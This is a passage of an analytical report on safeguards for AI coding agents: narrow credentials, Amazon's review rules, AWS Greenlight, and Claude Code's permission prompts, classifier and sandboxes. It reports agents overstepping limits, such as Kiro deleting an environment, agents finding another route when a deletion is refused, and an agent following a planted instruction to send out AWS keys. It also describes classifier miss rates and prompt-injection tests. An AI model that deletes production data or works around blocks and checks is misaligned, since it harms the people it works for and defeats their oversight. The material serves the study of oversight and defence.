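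The 48-hour delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers' software had stopped working. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at five on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours run out at five on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The customer also needs a way to cancel. Railway's storage buckets, which hold files, already had a waiting period before deletion, but according to *Changelog #0303* (2026), customers couldn't cancel a pending deletion from the dashboard until August.

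The delay applies to deleting the disk but not to commands sent to the database on it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables with a database command asked for the same rescue that PocketOS received. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a volume. The Replit agent also deleted data with a database command. The better remedy for such deletions is to restore the database to a chosen moment, as owners of Replit apps can. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a version that puts the restored database in a separate service and leaves the original unchanged, so a mistaken restore doesn't destroy data.

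Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev enabled it in both Terraform and AWS after his accident. He concedes that a command can still remove the protection, and an agent trying to finish a clean-up may do that and carry on. The setting is a hard limit only if the agent's credential can't change it.

None of this replaces a backup that the agent can't reach, because a copy that the same key can delete is lost with the original. Alexeyondata now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. If the copies Terraform doesn't manage are in the same AWS account as the platform, an administrator's key could still delete them. Keeping them in a second account, with keys that the agent never sees, removes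 that risk.

### How scope widens

Narrow credentials take work to set up. A company with five agents and three environments needs 30 keys if it wants separate ones for reading and writing, while a single account token would cover everything. In January, three months before the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) wrote that users usually created a token by hand, pasted it into another service and had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". When a key is too narrow, it causes an error straight away and someone widens it, but nobody has a reason to narrow an overly broad key until something goes wrong.

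Old keys also accumulate. A developer who makes a new Prisma password might assume it replaces the old one, but Datta warns that the old one keeps working until somebody disables it. PocketOS's domain token was a similar leftover. It did no harm while only people used the computer, because nobody trying to fix staging would have searched unrelated files for a key, whereas an agent can search all of them in seconds.

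In September 2026 Railway added a command that connects an agent through the developer's existing login. This is easier than issuing the agent a separate credential, but the agent presumably gets whatever access the developer has, much as Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions. In August, however, Railway began testing access groups, which limit each team member to certain projects, though only for large customers.

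The October attack forced Railway to invalidate every user's tokens, including any broad ones left over from old jobs. Customers had to create new ones while trying to get their apps running again. The page for creating tokens still offers a "No workspace" option, which creates a token that works in all of a customer's workspaces.

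## Amazon: human review of production changes over one year

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can damage. Many companies also have a second person review changes before they reach the live system. Amazon changed its position on such reviews several times between December 2025 and December 2026. It tightened the rules after an agent's mistake and again after two outages on its shopping site. By the end of the year, it was selling a product meant to let agents work without a person approving each step.

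### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, was down for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated an environment. Kiro was using the permissions of the engineer operating it, and nobody else had to approve the deletion.

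Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

In both accounts, the interruption affected a single service and someone had broader access than they should have had. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro made the change. It later made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the report that no second person had to approve the deletion.

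Amazon is right that a faulty role is dangerous whoever uses it, but its argument is weaker at explaining why the deletion happened. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described how an agent told to upgrade a database can fixate on one destructive method, such as deleting the database and recreating it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* calls this "goal-seeking behavior" and notes that it needs no malicious input. Kiro reportedly did much the same. In the earlier formula, the faulty role raised c, the cost of a harmful action, and the agent's tendency to fixate probably raised p, the share of its actions that are harmful.

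The new safeguard may also leave a gap, because reviewing access is different from reviewing changes. After a colleague approves an agent's access, the agent can still delete an environment unless the deletion needs its own approval.

### The March outages

Amazon's shopping site had four "high-severity" incidents in one week in March, according to Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*. In one, shoppers couldn't see prices, open their accounts or check out for six hours. Business Insider reported figures from internal documents for two of the outages. The company lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March, and according to the documents, its AI assistant, Q, contributed to the outage. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March, after someone made a change outside the formal approval process.

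Amazon called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times report republished by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established".

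Amazon disputed the coverage and pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. It said that the outages were unrelated to one another, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

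If this is correct, the outage weakens the case for human review. The AI tool only gave advice, and the person between it and the live system passed the error on. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake only by knowing something the tool doesn't, in this case that the wiki page was out of date. A second reviewer who checked the change against the same page would have approved it too.

The much larger loss on 5 March had no reported AI involvement. Amazon had an approval process, but someone could change the live system without using it. More reviewers wouldn't have helped with that. The deployment software has to refuse any change without a recorded approval.

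Roytburg (2026) suggested that the outages could show why companies automate only about 33% of software and mathematical tasks when AI could in theory handle 94%. The outages are weak evidence for this because, by Amazon's account, AI played a part in only one of them, and the problems in that case were an old document and a system that let one error spread.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

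Amazon responded with a 90-day reset covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two people to review it. The company called this "controlled friction". In Perrow's terms, it put slack back into a system that had become too tightly coupled.

Accounts differed on whom the new rules covered. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial is compatible with the reset, which depended on the system being changed, not on who or what had written the code. A rule based on the system is also easier to enforce, because software can identify which system a change will affect but often can't detect whether an engineer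 had help from an AI tool.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how independently the two people work. Suppose, for illustration, that each would catch 60% of harmful changes alone. If they work independently, the second catches 60% of what the first missed, so together they catch 84%. But the second may relax after seeing a colleague's approval. If the second then catches only 20% of what the first missed, together they catch 68%, for the same amount of reviewing time.

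If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended on 8 June. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether it lifted the two-reviewer rule, extended it or made it permanent. People may follow an inconvenient rule more faithfully when they know it will end, but the pressure that led someone to bypass the approval process on 5 March has no set end date.

### Reviewing everything, and doubting review

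During the reset, The Register interviewed Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon Stores, the retail business. The article's subheading, as reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, gives his team's advice as "No shortcuts, human-review everything". The headline contrasted this with an AWS keynote that "hypes AI as magic".

Two months later Brandwine told the same publication that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day, but whose discipline slips after weeks of false alarms until she misses a real emergency. Brandwine has applied the idea of normalisation of deviance to computer security since at least 2017. The Next Web's account of the interview doesn't include measurements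 of how fast attention declines, but Claude Code usage records provide some.

Tarcza and Brandwine were probably talking about different kinds of review. A code reviewer sees a finished change with its tests and can spend an afternoon on it. Someone supervising an agent gets a stream of small requests, and the work stops until they answer each one. A person can trust the first kind of review and doubt the second. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, was still stressing in July how important it is to be able to review and fact-check code.

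Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity in the logs, and whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage it causes, even if they didn't approve the step that caused it. Separate identities fix part of what went wrong in December, when Kiro used its operator's permissions. Responsibility alone may lower p by making people think harder before they deploy an agent, but it doesn't raise g, the share of harmful actions that a gate stops, because it can't block a deletion as it happens.

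Brandwine's proposal could also be unfair to the person who deployed the agent if they had no realistic way to foresee what it would do. IBM, which wants human accountability at every stage of AI development, has raised the same objection to putting humans in the loop, warning that it amounts to "liability laundering".

Amazon relies on layers of permissions for prevention. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and a narrower policy is generated for each task. Brandwine also found that an agent told only that it lacks permission to delete a database looks for another way to reach the same goal. Amazon got "dramatically better results" by explaining that the deletion would affect production. An explanation in a prompt is useful, but it is still only an instruction, like Lemkin's code freeze.

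### Whether reviewers can keep up

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. Suppose a team of ten engineers makes 20 changes a day, and one person spends 20 minutes reviewing each change. Each engineer then spends an average of 40 minutes a day on reviews. If agents double the number of changes and a new rule requires two reviewers per change, that rises to two hours and 40 minutes. It rises further if the agents write larger changes. The team can hire more people, review less carefully, or let some changes through unreviewed.

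Data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, suggest that heavy AI use strains code review. The company's 2025 report, *The AI Productivity Paradox*, drew on records from more than 10,000 developers. On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more changes, and reviews took 91% longer. Faros AI's later data also showed more changes being merged without any review.

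These figures describe Faros's customers, not Amazon, and Faros benefits when managers worry about these problems. The figures are also correlations, and teams that adopted AI early may have differed in other ways. The records show whether someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person read the code. An unreviewed change could be anything from a spelling correction to a new payment system. The data are therefore better evidence that review is under strain than of any resulting damage.

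Amazon's own incentives add to the volume of code that people must review. In October the company revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says the outcome of an engineer's work matters more than the tools used. The accompanying memo calls adoption rates and token usage (the amount of text a model processes) deeply flawed measures. But Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools, and warns that individuals who don't adopt them are falling behind. An engineer who reads both messages has good reason to produce more code with AI.

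### What Greenlight checks

AWS announced Greenlight on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, its annual conference. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of using an agent because it is always waiting. Greenlight is meant to let agents do high-stakes work, such as moving money or handling customer data, without that wait. A program checks each action against rules that people approved in advance.

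Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the shop would restrict the agent. The agent starts with no access to tools or network addresses, and staff choose which to allow. A language model then drafts rules from the shop's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. One rule might require the agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund.

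Greenlight translates the rules into formal logic and uses automated reasoning to work out what follows from them. This reveals contradictions between rules and ways the agent could reach resources it shouldn't. Before accepting a rule, the staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. The approved rules then go to a gateway that checks the agent's tool calls, or to a sandbox. For example, if the agent requests a refund without checking the customer's identity, the gateway blocks the request before it runs. The agent can't see or change the rules, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*.

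AWS already sold a service that enforced rules outside the agent. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) cites the analyst Frank Dickson on what Greenlight adds. Greenlight checks the possible orders in which an agent could call its tools and looks for any that break a rule. It can also find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, the shop's agent may be allowed to read the customer list and to send emails, which together let it email the list to a stranger. A reviewer who approves one action at a time could easily miss this, and the earlier formula doesn't account for it.

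AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job, but agents often notice and correct their mistakes.

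Greenlight removes only the errors that break a rule. A refund to the wrong customer, for the right amount and after a proper identity check, breaks none. If 60% of the agent's errors break a rule, and the agent recovers each time the gateway blocks it, the remaining error rate is 0.04% per step. The chance of finishing without an error rises to about 67%, which is much better but still leaves a mistake in one job in three. An AWS director told Millward that Greenlight offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement", but that claim covers only the rules, not the quality of the agent's work.

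The proofs also rest on assumptions, which Dickson credits AWS with documenting openly. Greenlight assumes a tool's report is true, so a faulty identity check that returns "verified" defeats the refund rule. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. Some questions get no answer. The analysis covers the gateway that the customer names. It doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one, so a forgotten key like the one PocketOS left in a file could still let the agent bypass the named gateway.

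The hardest part is writing the rules. A shop can cap refunds at a fixed amount, but "use good judgement with upset customers" can't become a formal rule until someone decides what it means. Many company policies are known only to a few long-serving employees. Dickson objects that a mathematical proof that a rulebook is consistent doesn't show that it is right. The 2 March outage is a warning because Greenlight drafts rules from the same kind of internal documents that misled Amazon's AI tool. A rule drafted from an outdated page would be wrong, and the gateway would enforce it every time.

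Applied to the year's incidents, Greenlight would have helped less than its launch suggests.

| Incident | Would two reviewers have helped? | Would a rule on agents' tool calls have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| December: Kiro deleted an environment | Probably, if they had to approve the deletion itself | Yes, if a rule prohibited it and the agent had no other route |
| 2 March: an engineer followed outdated advice | Only if one of them knew it was outdated | Probably not, because a person acted on the advice |
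| 5 March: a change went around the approval process | Only if software refused changes without approval | Only if the change had to pass through the gateway |

Greenlight clearly fits only the December incident, which was by far the least costly of the three. The two shopping outages mainly needed a deployment system that nobody could bypass and better limits on how far one error could spread.

### Erosion or replacement

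Human review both eroded and tightened during the year, and the erosion came first. According to the Financial Times, a deletion in December needed no second approval. On 5 March, someone bypassed the formal process. Amazon tightened its rules after each incident, so its formal policy was getting stricter while everyday practice still let some changes through without full review. There is no good evidence that the two-reviewer rule itself eroded, since it had an end date from the start.

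The replacement is deliberate, and Amazon's executives openly argue for it. If attention fades as quickly as Brandwine believes, having people approve every action causes delay without adding much protection. That is a reasonable argument for moving human review from single actions to rules. Other AWS products take a similar approach. According to GeekWire, a security agent called AWS Continuum starts in a supervised "learn mode" and earns permission to act alone.

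But nothing Amazon has published shows that Greenlight has replaced reviewers on its own critical systems. The product is in preview, and the companies set to use it are customers and partners such as Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit firm. The clearest case of Amazon doing without human review is AWS Emulator, whose team neither wrote nor reviewed its code. It runs on developers' own machines, where a fault does far less harm than one in the shopping site's checkout. Speed is plainly part of the appeal. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

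Greenlight could also become less protective over time. After deployment, it analyzes records of agents' actions and proposes new rules, which a team compares and approves. AWS expects agents to need a person's help less often as the rules improve. If a rule repeatedly slows an agent down, a proposal to loosen it will look sensible, and so will the next one. Proposals should arrive much less often than an agent's individual requests, so people may read them more carefully. But each approval changes what the agent may do on every later run, so if a tired reviewer approves a bad rule, the gateway will repeat the mistake each time it applies that rule.

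## Claude Code: what happens to permission prompts with use

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be used to check Brandwine's claim that people soon get worse at approving an agent's actions. Claude Code originally asked a person to approve almost every command. By late November 2026, a program made most of those decisions by default.

Claude Code was originally designed to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and to wait for an answer. To fix a failing test, for example, it might ask to run the test, edit a file, install a missing package and run the test again. Each answer takes a few seconds, but if the developer steps away, work stops at the next request until they return. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes one practitioner who felt that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

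### How users got rid of the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although the two figures may not cover the same users or kinds of prompt. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless.

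Better evidence comes from the users who switched the prompts off. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops.)

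Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for work that goes wrong slowly, but nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither reason has much to do with dangerous commands. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

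Other users kept the prompts but wrote exceptions to them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python. Allowing Python is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send a request to a hosting provider. A developer who adds the rule to stop prompts about a test script has approved those actions too. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

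Independent studies have found the same habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about permission prompts. Only three read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. In the larger survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents to such surveys tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real figures are probably worse.

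Developers who know the risks don't seem to review agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported none. This gap remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which was needed because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

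### What 1,053 testers let through

To measure people's attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its action classifier's decisions on the same commands.

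The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
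| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester to the classifier raises the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they refused only six. Commands that get past the classifier therefore seem to be harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a poor backup for it.

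In the invented example from the start, an approval gate that stopped 60% of harmful actions cut the daily loss from $800 to $320. A gate that stopped only the share these testers did would have cut it to $691. The classifier would have cut it to $88, and both together to $84.

Approval fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue doesn't explain why they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh.

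One likely cause is that prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a proper decision. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run.

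The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out their own company's database. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to justify making the classifier the default. The 89% is also incomplete without the share of safe commands blocked, because a program that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

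People performed much better in other experiments. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. They knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, whereas a developer may go weeks without seeing one. Their vigilance also led them to refuse a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

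Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9%, so nearly halving the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. Some participants may have liked the extras, though. More than 80% in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

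Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance, much as Amazon does with Greenlight. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed each action. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions those rules referred to them. A company's security staff would probably write firmer rules than a member of the public does in an 11-minute session, but an "ask" rule would still depend on the judgment of the person who answers the prompt.

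### How the classifier works

Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026 as part of "auto mode", and in August began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's user guide, recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start with manual prompts.

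Fixed rules decide the easy cases. Claude Code refuses any action the user has prohibited, and it lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without consulting the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad exceptions, such as a rule allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. A fast filter first allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reasons through it before deciding again. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

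The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions from a web page. But without this information, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it.

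By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform. But a user can lift many blocks by naming the action and its target, and Grigorev had agreed to that deletion. The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". Such a limit is stronger than Lemkin's code freeze because a separate model checks the agent's actions against it. The limit can still fail if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule when a user needs a guarantee.

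The second stage reduces unnecessary blocks but misses more harmful actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

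In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. A user shown a permission prompt would know whether they had meant to allow that, provided they read it.

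Successful blocks are rarely made public, but Anthropic describes three from its own offices. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

### Independent tests of the classifier

Outside researchers have found the classifier much weaker on tasks designed to expose its limits. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. Of all the changes the agent made, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing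 a file. Of the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the researchers chose hard cases and Anthropic's figure came from everyday work. The rates also come from the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has added many rules since. Even so, people often give agents vague instructions such as "clean up the old branches."

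The other weakness is that a command's text may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to update a database with `make migrate`. That command runs instructions stored in a project file, which in this case also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. A tired developer would probably have done the same, since the user had requested that exact command.

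Across 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and in 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. The improvement is modest, and the comparison is imperfect because the runs without approval used different software around the agent, and auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's. The researchers also built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy and records what changed before deciding whether to keep the result. When this replaced the classifier in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. This suggests that part of the problem is the information available to the approver, which better judgement alone won't fix.

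### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

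The flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

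Manual sessions could have a higher rate of serious harm just because more of them touch production. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of manual sessions and 10% of auto mode sessions touch production, and that one in five of those goes wrong in either mode. Serious harm then occurs in 6% of manual sessions and 2% of auto mode sessions, close to Anthropic's figures, even though the two modes are equally safe. Given the experiment with testers, the real data may well reflect a true difference in safety, but they can't establish one.

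Speed is still a strong reason for companies to accept the change. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If the agent had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped at its first request while he slept.

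### Plans get more attention than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it edits anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to read and object when an agent shows them something worth reading.

Users see a plan once per task, in ordinary language, when changing course is still easy. A permission prompt often shows a single line of code and requires a decision in the middle of the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that prompts for individual commands, the most common kind in real products, give users the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give them the most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes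 were also less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without scrutiny.

People reject plans because they prefer another design or because the agent has misunderstood the job, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. Those are also the main reasons developers give for stepping in while an agent works. In the same survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. No one has published a version of the experiment with 1,053 testers that hides the dangerous step in a plan.

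Plan approval and command approval also catch different mistakes. If Kiro had proposed a plan to delete and recreate an environment, a reviewer could have objected to it. But a plan to run the database migration is sensible, and only a check on the command or its effects would have found the three deleted tables. After approving a plan in Claude Code, a user can let the agent continue in auto mode, where the classifier checks the individual steps.

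An agent can also keep pursuing the same approach after a user refuses a command. Suppose a developer refuses a request to delete a database, and the agent then proposes to empty each table. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" 40 times may simply be tired.

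### Codex and other agents

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that users previously chose between frequent approvals and full access with no oversight. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, and a second agent now reviews its requests to act outside it. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and the second agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

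That approval rate is higher than the 97% for people using Claude Code, which again shows that such rates are a poor measure of safety. The news site Claw Times reports that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in artificial tests. This is close to the 89% from Anthropic's experiment, but the two companies used different commands, and OpenAI was also testing its own product.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads in order to take control of it. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models rather than the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the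 default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running a malicious package that a project's own instructions tell it to install.

### What people should still review

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. An experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands casts some doubt on this advice, but the testers faced a stream of routine requests, whereas the advice concerns a few important changes that someone reads properly. Developers seem to want to review such changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to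 check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Claude Code has "ask" rules, which force a prompt even in auto mode. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day, and three of them change the live system. If there is a rule for each kind of production change, the developer answers three prompts and leaves the other 297 to the classifier. At five minutes each, reading the three takes 15 minutes, while reading all 300 would take 25 hours.

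However, an "ask" rule matches a command's text, so a rule for `terraform apply` won't match a script that runs the same command under another name. A narrower credential would restrict the script as well.

Fewer prompts may not be enough either. Yan's participants were no stricter with ten prompts than with 18, and even Anthropic's freshest testers approved most of the dangerous commands. A production prompt would probably work better if it showed the expected effect, such as "this deletes three tables and there is no backup", instead of a command like `make migrate`.

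## Sandboxes for coding agents: what isolation protects and what it costs

Permission prompts and classifiers control whether an agent's command runs, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach as it runs. A bad command therefore does less damage, even if a tired developer has approved it. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all include a sandbox. It is on by default in Codex and Cursor, but Claude Code users have to turn it on.

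A sandbox can stop some actions that an approver would miss. In February 2026 a security researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's keys for Amazon's cloud and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted an action is little help here, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in the agent's environment could have stopped it, by blocking access to the key file or blocking the outgoing message.

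### How the isolation works

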